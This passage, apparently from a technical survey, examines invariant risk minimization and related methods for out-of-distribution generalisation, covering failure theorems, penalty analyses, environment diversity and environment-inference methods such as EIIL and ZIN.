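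Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep the original constraint but use a different training procedure to satisfy it. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to reduce the average's error in that classifier's environment, and is at an equilibrium when no such adjustment reduces this error. The average is then an invariant predictor, provided that sums and multiples of the allowed classifiers are also allowed. This is because if some allowed classifier w′ had lower error than the average in one environment, that environment's classifier could be changed to make the average equal w′, so training would not be at an equilibrium.

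This removes IRMv1's restriction to a linear classifier, but training may never converge. On coloured images of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75% as the classifier repeatedly started and stopped relying on colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy was near the lower figure.

IRM can also fail when the true features determine the label completely. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two binary features, shape and background, in which the label always equals the shape. A classifier that gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of ½ makes no mistakes in any training environment. It is therefore optimal in all of them, however many there are, but it can fail if the background takes a value never seen in training. They propose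 choosing the accurate invariant predictor whose output has the least entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. In practice, they add a multiple of the output's variance to the IRMv1 objective.

Researchers are still proposing penalties of this kind. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) penalises predictors whose squared error is unevenly spread over the range of their predictions. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) corrects a gradient penalty for the bias that arises when missing labels are filled in.

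Similar-looking penalties can behave quite differently as their weight increases. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a model in which the strength of a feature is the product of two trained weights. The final reliance on a spurious feature is

max(0, a − √(μ(μ + λ₂s))) / (m + λ₄s)

where a is how well the feature predicts the label, s is how much it varies between environments, μ is the strength of ordinary weight decay and m is the curvature of the loss. λ₂ and λ₄ are the weights of two kinds of penalty. With a = m = s = 1 and μ = 0.1, the reliance is 0.9 without any penalty. Setting λ₂ to 9.9 removes the feature entirely, whereas setting λ₄ to 9.9 leaves a reliance of 0.08, and no finite value removes it.

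For weakly used features, IRMv1 and V-REx both act mainly like the λ₄ penalty. In experiments with small networks, V-REx gradually reduced reliance on the spurious feature as the penalty rose. With IRM, reliance changed less regularly and did not always fall, so a slightly higher λ may not reduce it.

### A philosophical case for invariance

Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, defends its underlying idea on more general grounds in *Against All Likelihood*. The paper criticises maximum likelihood, the principle used to train large language models, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text in its training data. Lopez-Paz argues that high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable events happen, such as lottery wins, and a lie repeated often enough in the training data becomes probable. If one large source says that the capital of France is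 Berlin and every other source says Paris, we rely on the agreement between sources rather than the number of repetitions.

The positive argument builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all "admissible transformations", such as changes of observer or method of measurement. Lopez-Paz defends this in four ways:

- Invariance is a guide to what is objective. In special relativity, the length of an object depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events does not.
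- It is also a guide to what is real. No mechanical experiment can detect absolute velocity, so physicists do not count it as a real quantity.
- Invariant beliefs are useful in more situations, because acting on them keeps working when circumstances change.
- Relations outlast the objects that theories postulate. Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived after physicists gave up the ether he thought light travelled through.

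In IRM, the environments play the part of the transformations and the shared classifier is what stays the same.

The argument depends on knowing which transformations are admissible, and Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no general recipe for this. Nozick's answer was that scientists work out the facts and the admissible transformations together, using each to correct the other. This is plausible for physics over centuries but is little help to someone with data from two hospitals. Agreement between environments also does not establish a cause. The regression that included the thermometer was stable too when two environments differed only in the spread of X₁.

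The case for invariance as a standard is also separate from the case for IRM as an algorithm. Lopez-Paz concedes that evidence of IRM's superiority to ERM "was limited", and attributes this to difficult optimisation and the small amount of information in a label. As an alternative, Lopez-Paz sketches a procedure for language models in which one asks the model for perspectives that might change the answer to a question, has it answer from each one, and keeps only what the answers share. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer. The essay reports no tests of the procedure, and notes that it cannot catch an error that runs through the whole training corpus.

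Lopez-Paz argues that models need a separate principle of invariance because the world keeps producing new environments, so a deployed model will always meet some that were missing from its training data. This answers the main objection Lopez-Paz considers, that enough training data would cover every correlation under every condition and make such a principle unnecessary.

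## When several environments are still not enough

The 2019 theorem guarantees that IRM works for linear models with enough environments, but it does not cover fewer environments or neural networks. Several theorists have since constructed examples of IRM failing in these settings. Most of these examples assume correct environment labels and unlimited data, so the failures come from the objective rather than sampling error.

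### More spurious features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification problem with latent features. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment, and it shifts the average of two groups of features:

- invariant features: z_c = y·μ_c + normal noise with variance σ_c²
- spurious features: z_e = y·μ_e + normal noise with variance σ_e²

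The values of μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment. The training data contain only x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is a fixed function that loses no information. For photographs, z_c might describe the animal and z_e the scenery. IRM should find the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only z_c.

Suppose f and the representation are both linear and there are d_e spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the optimal invariant predictor is IRM's best solution if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training error.

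An invented example with two environments and two spurious features shows how this happens. The labels are equally common and all noise has variance 1. An invariant feature C has mean y in both environments. Spurious feature A has mean 2y in the first environment and y in the second, and spurious feature B has the reverse. The best coefficient for a feature with mean m·y and variance s² is 2m/s². For A alone, this is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so IRM rejects A, and it rejects B for the same reason. But the sum A + B has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 3 in both, and IRM accepts it.

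| Rule uses | Error in both training environments | Error if A and B have means −2y and −y |
|---|---|---|
| C | 16% | 16% |
| A + B | 2% | 98% |
| C and A + B | 1% | 93% |

IRM selects the last rule because it satisfies the constraint and has the lowest training error. ERM with a linear classifier selects the same rule here.

The general construction looks for a direction p in the space of spurious features such that

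p·μ_e = σ_e²·μ̃ in every training environment

for some constant μ̃. The combined feature p·z_e then has the same ratio of mean to variance everywhere, and so the same best coefficient. This is one equation per environment with d_e unknowns, so it has a solution as long as the environments number at most d_e and their means are linearly independent. One more environment usually rules the combination out. In the example, a third environment with the same noise would do so unless its means for A and B also added up to 3y.

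The combined feature can be very informative. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that under some conditions a predictor that ignores the invariant features satisfies the constraint and beats the optimal invariant predictor, as A + B does in the table. They expect these conditions to hold most often when spurious features far outnumber environments.

In a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features, a predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly performed like ERM, and like ERM it failed when that relation reversed. With more than six, IRM came close to the optimal invariant predictor. Training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned λ and the learning rate.

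The threshold depends on the number of latent spurious features rather than the number of pixels, which makes it more favourable to IRM than the 2019 theorem in that respect. But scenery, lighting and cameras can probably vary in more ways than most datasets have environments. The same results apply to V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

### Invariant only near the training data

With a nonlinear representation, a predictor can behave invariantly on the training data and like ERM elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one by drawing a ball around the average of the spurious features for each label in each training environment. The representation is

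- Φ(x) = z_c, if z_e lies inside one of the balls
- Φ(x) = (z_c, z_e), if z_e lies outside all of them

and the classifier on top uses the coefficients that ERM would choose for both groups of features. Inside the balls, the spurious features are missing and the predictor is the optimal invariant one. Outside, it is the ERM predictor.

The balls can contain almost all the training data because of how distances behave in high dimensions. If each spurious feature has noise with variance 1, a point's squared distance from its average is the sum of d_e squared noise terms. This sum is about d_e, and its relative variation shrinks as d_e grows, so nearly every point lies at a distance close to √d_e. For balls of radius √(2d_e), the share of training points outside is at most

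p = exp(−d_e/8)

which is 29% for 10 spurious features, about four in a million for 100, and 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for 1,000.

IRMv1 averages a gradient over the training data and penalises its square. Points inside the balls contribute nothing to the average, because the classifier is already optimal for them. Only the share p outside the balls contributes, so the penalty is proportional to p² times a factor that grows only in proportion to d_e and to the average squared length of the spurious means. With 100 spurious features, p² is about 10⁻¹¹. The ERM rule also has lower training error than the invariant rule on the few points outside, which counteracts the remaining penalty. Distinguishing this predictor from the invariant one would require exponentially many examples.

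A new environment can expose the difference without being very unusual. With 100 spurious features, training points lie about 10 units from their average, and the balls have a radius of about 14. If the averages in a new environment are 20 units from all the old ones, its points lie about 22 units from the old averages, so nearly all of them are outside the balls. The predictor then makes the same mistakes as ERM. If the new environment reverses the spurious features' relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor's error can exceed 97%.

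The theorem shows that IRM's objective permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one, and a network would need an oddly shaped representation to implement it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the example relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Their own counterexample has only four possible inputs, all of which occur in every environment.

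### What a fixed linear classifier lets through

Kamath and colleagues reduce each Colored MNIST image to two bits, X₁ and X₂. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the digit's shape and differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ represents the colour and differs from Y with probability β, which is 20% in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

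They compare ERM with two versions of IRM. True IRM allows any classifier on top of the representation, while the linear version allows only a multiple of the representation's output, as IRMv1 does. The loss is half the squared error:

| Method | Prediction if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1 | Prediction if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
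| True IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictions for X₁ = −1 are the same with the signs swapped. The linear version relies on colour even more than ERM does, and has the highest test loss. All three predictors give predictions with the same sign as X₁, so they would make identical yes-or-no decisions, and the harm is in how confident those predictions are.

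The gap arises because the linear constraint is weaker. True IRM requires the average label to be the same in every environment for each value of the representation. The linear version requires only that

E[φ(X)·(φ(X) − Y)] = 0 in every environment

where φ(X) is the prediction. Write a for the prediction when both bits are 1, and b for the prediction when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1. For predictors with the symmetry in the table, the condition becomes

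a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal for two values of β, they are equal for all values. The equation has two solutions that ignore colour, a = b = 0.8 and a = b = 0. It also has two that use colour, a = 0.96 with b = 0.29 and a = 0.29 with b = 0.96.

The solutions that use colour satisfy the linear constraint because their errors cancel. At β = 0.25, the average label is 0.93 when the bits agree and 0.50 when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1. Predictions of 0.96 and 0.29 are slightly too high in the first case, which is common, and much too low in the second, which is rare. The constraint tests only one correction, multiplying all the predictions by a constant, and no constant can correct both errors at once.

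Adding more environments of this kind cannot help, because the unwanted solutions satisfy the constraint at every β. Linear IRM selects the solution with the lowest training loss, and that solution ignores colour only if the average β in training is roughly between 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing λ in IRMv1 gives a worse predictor in this example, because it moves the solution from the ERM predictor towards the linear IRM one.

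In the original version of Colored MNIST, where shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and colour disagrees less often in training, linear IRM finds the same predictor as true IRM, so its success there was weak evidence that it would work in other settings. When Kamath and colleagues trained small neural networks in the new setting, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM and performed about as well.

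Even true IRM can select a poor predictor when more than one predictor is invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe two features, X₁ and X₂, each with values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone, so either feature alone gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor can use both. X₁ is zero a third of the time in every environment, whereas the share of zeros in X₂ varies from almost none to almost all. If X₂ is rarely zero in training, IRM selects the predictor based on X₂, because X₂ is informative more often than X₁. That predictor is nearly useless in an environment where X₂ is nearly always zero.

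Exact constraints are also fragile with finite data. Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. Linear IRM had found a useful invariant predictor, but after the change it returned the rule that always predicts zero. A softer penalty can tolerate such errors if λ isn't too large for the amount of data.

### When the label gives too little information

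In their work on the information bottleneck, Ahuja and colleagues assume that a linear boundary in the space of invariant features determines the label, possibly with random errors. They prove that if the training data leave a gap on both sides of this boundary, every deterministic algorithm fails in some target environment that these assumptions allow.

Suppose the true rule is that the label is 1 when Z₁ is positive, and that in training Z₁ is always below −1 or above 1 while Z₂ stays between −3 and 3. The rule "the label is 1 when Z₁ is greater than 0.2·Z₂" then fits the training data equally well. The two rules give different labels to a new point with Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 10, and we can't tell from the training data which is right, even if we add more environments with Z₁ and Z₂ in the same ranges.

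Linear regression avoids this problem because a numerical label carries more information than a class label. If Y = Z₁ + noise, fitting a regression to unlimited data from the same limited range would give Z₂ a coefficient of zero, and the fitted line could be extended as far as necessary. So the earlier guarantees for regression do not carry over to classification, the usual task with images.

Ahuja and colleagues rule out the bad case by assuming overlapping support, which means that every combination of invariant features in the target also occurs somewhere in training, though possibly much more or less often. Any further requirements depend on the spurious features and on whether the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that nothing else in the input improves the prediction once they are known. The invariant features are probably fully informative for most labels that people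 assign to photographs, since an annotator who can see the cow doesn't need the grass to identify it.

| Invariant features overlap | Spurious features overlap | Invariant features fully informative | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | No algorithm |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ERM and IRM |
| Yes | No | Yes | ERM or IRM with the bottleneck |
| Yes | Yes | No | IRM |
| Yes | No | No | IRM with the bottleneck |

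In the rows where IRM is necessary, there must also be enough environments, and they must differ sufficiently. The third row is the earlier case of shape and background, in which ERM and IRM can keep some weight on the background without making any extra training errors. The bottleneck removes that weight because it penalises entropy in the output, and the background adds variation there.

The bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint, because the simplest accurate rule may be spurious. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether exactly one of two binary features is present, while a single spurious feature matches the label more often in training than that rule does. The spurious feature has lower entropy than the pair, so the bottleneck alone would select it.

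Experiments on two versions of Colored MNIST fit this division. When the shape fully determined the label, the bottleneck raised ERM's accuracy from 60% to 72% and IRM's from 61% to 72%. When the labels were noisy and colour carried extra information, IRM's constraint raised accuracy more than the bottleneck did. ERM reached 17% alone and 50% with the bottleneck, while IRM reached 67% alone and 68% with it.

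### When IRM does minimise the worst case

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result that needs neither linearity nor normal noise. They divide the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The distribution of Y given X₁ is the same in every environment, and everything else may change arbitrarily. IRM's exact solution then minimises the worst-case squared error over all environments, under four conditions:

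- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of X₁.
- The representation has enough dimensions to preserve X₁.
- The probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

The proof shows that a representation invariant in all environments can depend only on X₁. Suppose it also depended on X₂. One could then construct an environment in which X₂ takes one value when the label falls in some range and another when it doesn't, and a second environment with the two values swapped. Both are allowed, since neither changes the distribution of Y given X₁. But the same value of the representation would imply opposite things about the label in the two environments, so the representation would not be invariant.

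The theorem depends mainly on the first condition, which is the one that fails in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear example. Toyota and Fukumizu say that this condition does not hold in general, and that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their setting. Their version for classification also requires at least two labels to be possible for every value of X₁, which rules out cases where shape fully determines the label. The theorem is about true IRM, so its guarantee does not extend to IRMv1.

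Kamath and colleagues partly answer when the first condition holds, for problems with finitely many inputs and labels. They describe the differences between environments with numerical parameters, such as β in the two-bit example. If we assume only that the probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, even infinitely many training environments may be too few, because the probabilities can follow a different pattern outside the range those environments cover. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, so that their values in a small region determine them everywhere, almost any two distinct environments are enough for true IRM. This is a strong assumption about the world, though many simple formulas satisfy it.

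Other positive results do not use IRM's objective. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) return to Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model and find the invariant features directly. One of their two methods, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs that have a positive label in each environment. These averages differ only in spurious directions, so the method discards the directions in which they vary and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. It needs one more environment than there are spurious features, as IRM does, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimisation.

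Their other method, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, however many spurious features there are. It compares the covariance matrices of the positive examples. In the model, the difference between two of these matrices is

(σ₁² − σ₂²)·BBᵀ

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the spurious features in the two environments and B is the matrix that mixes those features into the input. The invariant features have the same covariance in both and cancel out. Any direction in which the difference is zero is therefore invariant, provided that σ₁² and σ₂² differ.

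ISR-Cov shows that the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found is a limit of IRM and similar objectives, not of the problem itself. However, ISR-Cov assumes that all the spurious features share one variance, so their variances all change together. It would treat a spurious feature whose variance stayed the same as invariant. Both methods also assume that invariant features keep the same distribution given the label, so they could discard a genuine cause whose distribution varies, like exposure in the infection example.

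Photographs do not fit the linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied the methods to features from trained networks. On pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, an ERM network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 63% to 76% with ISR-Mean and 82% with ISR-Cov. The two backgrounds served as the environments, so the environment labels identified the spurious feature directly. Gains were much smaller for networks whose training had already corrected for the rare combinations.

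Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extend ISR-Mean to more than two classes. Using the information in each class reduces the number of environments needed to about d_e/k + 1, for d_e spurious features and k classes. With 100 spurious features and ten classes, for example, 11 environments would be enough instead of 101.

### How different the environments are

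Data from ten hospitals with the same equipment may be less useful than data from two with different equipment. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a diversity parameter, γ. It measures how much the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant features, differs between environments, using the spurious feature for which this difference is largest.

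In the main model, which is linear, each spurious feature equals the label times a coefficient, plus noise, and only the coefficients change between environments. Under the model's scaling, γ is the largest gap between environments in any one coefficient. If a feature's coefficient is 0.9 in one hospital and 0.4 in another, and no other coefficient differs more, γ is 0.5. If γ is zero, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

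Suppose the input has d dimensions, of which k are invariant, and there are m environments. The number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m·γ²)

The numerator is the number of quantities needed to fix a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. For example, a single angle fixes a line through the origin of a plane (k = 1, d = 2). With d = 100 and k = 10, it takes 900 quantities. Well above the critical size, the best method's squared error falls in proportion to k(d − k)/(n·m·γ²), where n is the number of examples per environment. Well below the critical size, every method's worst-case error stays above some constant.

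Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. Doubling the number of equally diverse environments halves the number of examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Zhou and colleagues conclude that collecting data from more varied environments is often better than collecting more from similar ones.

But a single spurious feature can make γ large while the others hardly change, so the formula also assumes that the environments differ by an amount comparable to γ in every spurious direction. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the problem is well behaved close to the correct solution.

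In simulations with γ at 0.1, methods correctly selected only 20% of the invariant features, compared with all of them at 0.6. The evidence from images is harder to interpret. For the bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues used a weaker overall link between bird and background as a stand-in for higher diversity. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74% to 86% for IRM, but ERM, which does not use environments, improved more, from 68% to 84%. On Colored MNIST with γ = 0, IRM's worst-group accuracy was still 7 points above ERM's. The environments there do not differ, so comparing them can hardly explain the gain, and the penalty probably helps in some other way too.

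### Identifiable but hard to find

Zhou and colleagues also prove that unlimited diversity and plenty of data may not be enough if computing time is limited. Unlike the NP-hardness result for measured variables, which concerns the worst case, this result is about randomly generated problems. It applies even with a single invariant direction and only two environments.

The proof begins with an assumption. Suppose there is a way to generate data (Z, Y) in which Y depends on Z only through one hidden combination, v·Z, where v has few non-zero entries. An exhaustive search can find v from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can come close. Zhou and colleagues then add one spurious feature:

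W = μ_e·Y + noise

where μ_e differs between the environments. In the combined data (Z, W), the invariant direction is v with a zero for W. Any fast algorithm that found this direction, even approximately, would also find v and contradict the assumption. The construction never uses v itself, so the generated data cannot give the answer away.

The result depends on its assumption being true. Similar assumptions are common in theoretical computer science, such as the belief that no fast algorithm can find a fairly small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues say that theirs does not follow from known results of that kind. The difficulty also has little to do with spurious correlations. W is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between environments, and finding v would be just as hard if W were absent. The theorem therefore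 shows that learning invariant features can be intractable, but not that the need to remove spurious features causes the intractability.

They also ran simulations in which many spurious features looked nearly invariant, although the simulations did not implement the construction in the proof. With 20 features, four of them invariant, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. There are only 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20, but the number of sets grows too quickly with the number of features for exhaustive search to work on images.

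Fast methods can do nearly as well when the problem has more structure. Zhou and colleagues list several such cases. In one, invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment. In another, a matrix comparing the environments clearly separates the two groups of features. ISR-Cov uses structure of this second kind, so it can replace the search with a single eigenvalue calculation.

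## Why a single undivided dataset cannot show which features are stable

Invariant prediction needs training data sorted by environment, but the data are often unsorted. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, treats its training data as one pool because clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata.

With a single environment, IRM reduces to ordinary training (ERM). Its constraint requires only that no other classifier on the same features have lower error in that environment, and the ERM solution satisfies this because it already has the lowest error of any available predictor. The penalties used in practice don't change the solution either. The derivative that IRMv1 penalises is zero at the ERM solution if the model can rescale its predictions, and V-REx penalises the variance of the error across environments, which is always zero when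 there is only one.

### Two worlds with the same training data

A better algorithm would not solve the problem. Suppose the labels 0 and 1 are equally common and each image has two binary features, the shape of a digit (X₁) and its colour (X₂). In training, the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 90% of the time, independently given the label. Two causal models fit these data equally well:

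- World A is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂. In the target, the mechanism for colour changes, and colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.
- World B is the chain X₂ → Y → X₁. In the target, the mechanism for shape changes, and shape agrees with the label only 25% of the time.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Target in world A | Target in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the shape | 75% | 75% | 25% |
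| Copy the colour (ERM) | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Always answer 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row because world B's target is world A's target with every label flipped. After the flip, shape agrees with the label 25% of the time and colour 90%. Flipping the labels reverses whether each prediction is correct, so the two accuracies sum to 100% for any rule, and no rule can beat 50% in both worlds.

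Unlabelled target images would not help us tell which feature to stop trusting either. We could detect a change, because shape and colour match in 70% of training images and 30% of target images, but the target figure is 30% in both worlds.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with images. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is the stable feature and colour the spurious one. The paper adds a second version that reverses these roles. In this version, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment, while shape agrees 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the environment. When each version's environments are pooled, the two versions have the same distribution of shape, colour and label. In each version's target data, the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time.

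One study compared ERM and IRM with two methods that do not use environment labels. EIIL infers environments from a first model's behaviour, and the learning-from-failures method gives more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong.

| Method | Has environment labels | Accuracy when colour is spurious | Accuracy when shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
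| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well on both versions. Lin and colleagues also prove that any pooled distribution of inputs and labels of the kind they study could have come from another causal process with different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original process. A method without environment labels therefore needs some other assumption, stated or implicit, to identify the invariant features.

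The theorem doesn't imply that all these processes are equally plausible. Most people would expect shape, rather than colour, to be the stable feature for recognising digits, but that expectation comes from knowledge outside the dataset.

Recent work on regression supports the same conclusion. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) finds that the invariant predictors can be impossible to identify when all environments are alike, and that adding dissimilar environments makes them identifiable in some cases. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments can be enough for OOD generalisation under interventions if every noise term in the causal model shifts in them.

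### Making environments by splitting the data

Splitting one dataset at random does not show which features are stable, because both halves follow the same distribution. With unlimited data, any predictor that is optimal in one half is also optimal in the other, so the IRM constraint still does not help separate stable features from unstable ones. With limited data, the halves differ only by sampling error.

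Splitting the data by label is worse, because it leaves no feature invariant. If one group contains all the 1s and the other all the 0s, the average label is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, whatever values the features take.

Splitting the data on an effect of the label causes a subtler version of this problem. Suppose we treat red images (X₂ = 1) and green images (X₂ = 0) in world A as two environments. Among images whose shape indicates a 1, the label is 1 for 96% of the red ones but only 25% of the green ones. Shape, the true cause, looks unstable, although it affects the label through the same mechanism in every image.

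ICP forbids splits on the label or its effects, but it allows a split on a variable that the label cannot affect, such as something that happened earlier. Peters and colleagues show that ICP's guarantee against false causes holds for such a split, but they leave open which causes it can identify. The split must still change how spurious features relate to the label. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023), which treats variables such as time as a continuous range of environments, shows that V-REx can fail to find the invariant feature with probability at least 1/4 when the split is so fine that each environment has too few examples.

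Researchers can run some checks on an artificial split. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information the features carry about the assigned environment, and requires the most informative feature to carry at least 0.05 nats (a unit of information). It also measures how closely the environment is tied to the label. The first check would catch a random split, but neither can establish that the right relation stayed fixed. Two hospitals with different scanners and the same disease rate could pass both checks even if their doctors defined the disease differently.

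### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, automate the split. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed, and assign the examples to two environments so as to make its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

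In world A, the reference model predicts the label from colour alone. The split that most exposes this reliance puts the 90% of images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the other 10% in a second. Colour then agrees with the label for every image in the first environment and none in the second, so IRM has to drop it. Shape's errors are independent of colour's, so shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments and IRM can keep it.

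The environments EIIL infers differ more in how well colour predicts the label than the original Colored MNIST environments, where colour was right 80% and 90% of the time. In Creager and colleagues' test, EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original labels and 13.8% for ERM.

In world B the training data are the same, so EIIL makes the same split and again drops colour, which is now the stable feature. That explains its 17.8% accuracy in Lin and colleagues' second test. EIIL assumes that the reference model relies mainly on spurious features. Creager and colleagues tested how EIIL depends on this assumption by varying the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. Above 20%, colour predicted the label better than shape, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. With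 a hand-built reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

The assumption is reasonable for some real data. On the photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60% to 79%, compared with 85% for a method given the true groups. It worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early, probably because networks learn easy features like background first. When the task was detecting toxic comments, EIIL raised the worst group's accuracy from 62% to 67%, compared with 70% with the true groups. But Creager and colleagues chose the settings for that test using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

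ERM's reliance on a spurious feature also depends on details of training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links this reliance to the strength of regularisation and the simplicity of the feature. An analyst who doesn't know which features are spurious cannot easily tell whether a reference model has learned them. Creager and colleagues suggest picking a reference model whose accuracy falls sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift, but an analyst with such data already has a second environment.

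Later methods change the procedure but still need a similar assumption. *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* retrains the reference model on the larger inferred environment and then splits the data again. In world A this would strengthen the model's reliance on colour, since colour always predicts the label correctly in that environment. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between inferring environments and training the invariant model, so each can improve the other. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports that EIIL enables invariant learning with only one Colored MNIST environment. This is compatible with the two-worlds argument, because colour is the spurious feature in Colored MNIST and ERM does learn it.

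*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses EIIL to infer groups when group labels are unavailable. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) motivates its search for environments by assuming that some representation has the same relation to the label in every environment, although its formal guarantees do not depend on this assumption.

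### ZIN: using the time or place of each example

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z recorded with each example, such as a date or location. In the two-worlds example, suppose colour agreed with the label 95% of the time last year and 85% this year, while shape agreed 75% of the time in both years. That would suggest world A. If colour had stayed at 90% while shape fell from 80% to 70%, that would suggest world B. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so we need the dates to tell the two worlds apart.

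ZIN trains a function ρ that assigns examples to K environments using Z alone. Alongside a shared classifier w, it trains a separate classifier wₖ for each environment. The objective is

R(w, Φ) + λ · Σ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)]

where Rₖ is the error in environment k. Each term in the sum measures how much a separate classifier would improve on the shared one. Training adjusts ρ and the separate classifiers to maximise the objective, and adjusts Φ and w to minimise it. The method therefore searches for the split that most exposes unstable features, then learns to do without those features.

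Success depends on two conditions. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known, X_v is the set of all invariant features, and X_s is any one spurious feature.

- H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every possible split ρ. Once the invariant features are known, Z adds nothing about the label.
- H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) is at least some positive constant for some split ρ. For each spurious feature, some split by Z must change its relation to the label.

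Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN then selects exactly the invariant features. ZIN drops some invariant features if the first condition fails and keeps some spurious ones if the second fails. The proofs cover selecting features and learning linear combinations of them, but not general neural networks.

The first condition rules out using the label, or any direct cause or direct effect of the label, as Z. It also rules out using each example's position in the dataset, since a split could then separate the examples by label. EIIL gives every example its own weight, which amounts to using position as Z, so it has no general guarantee.

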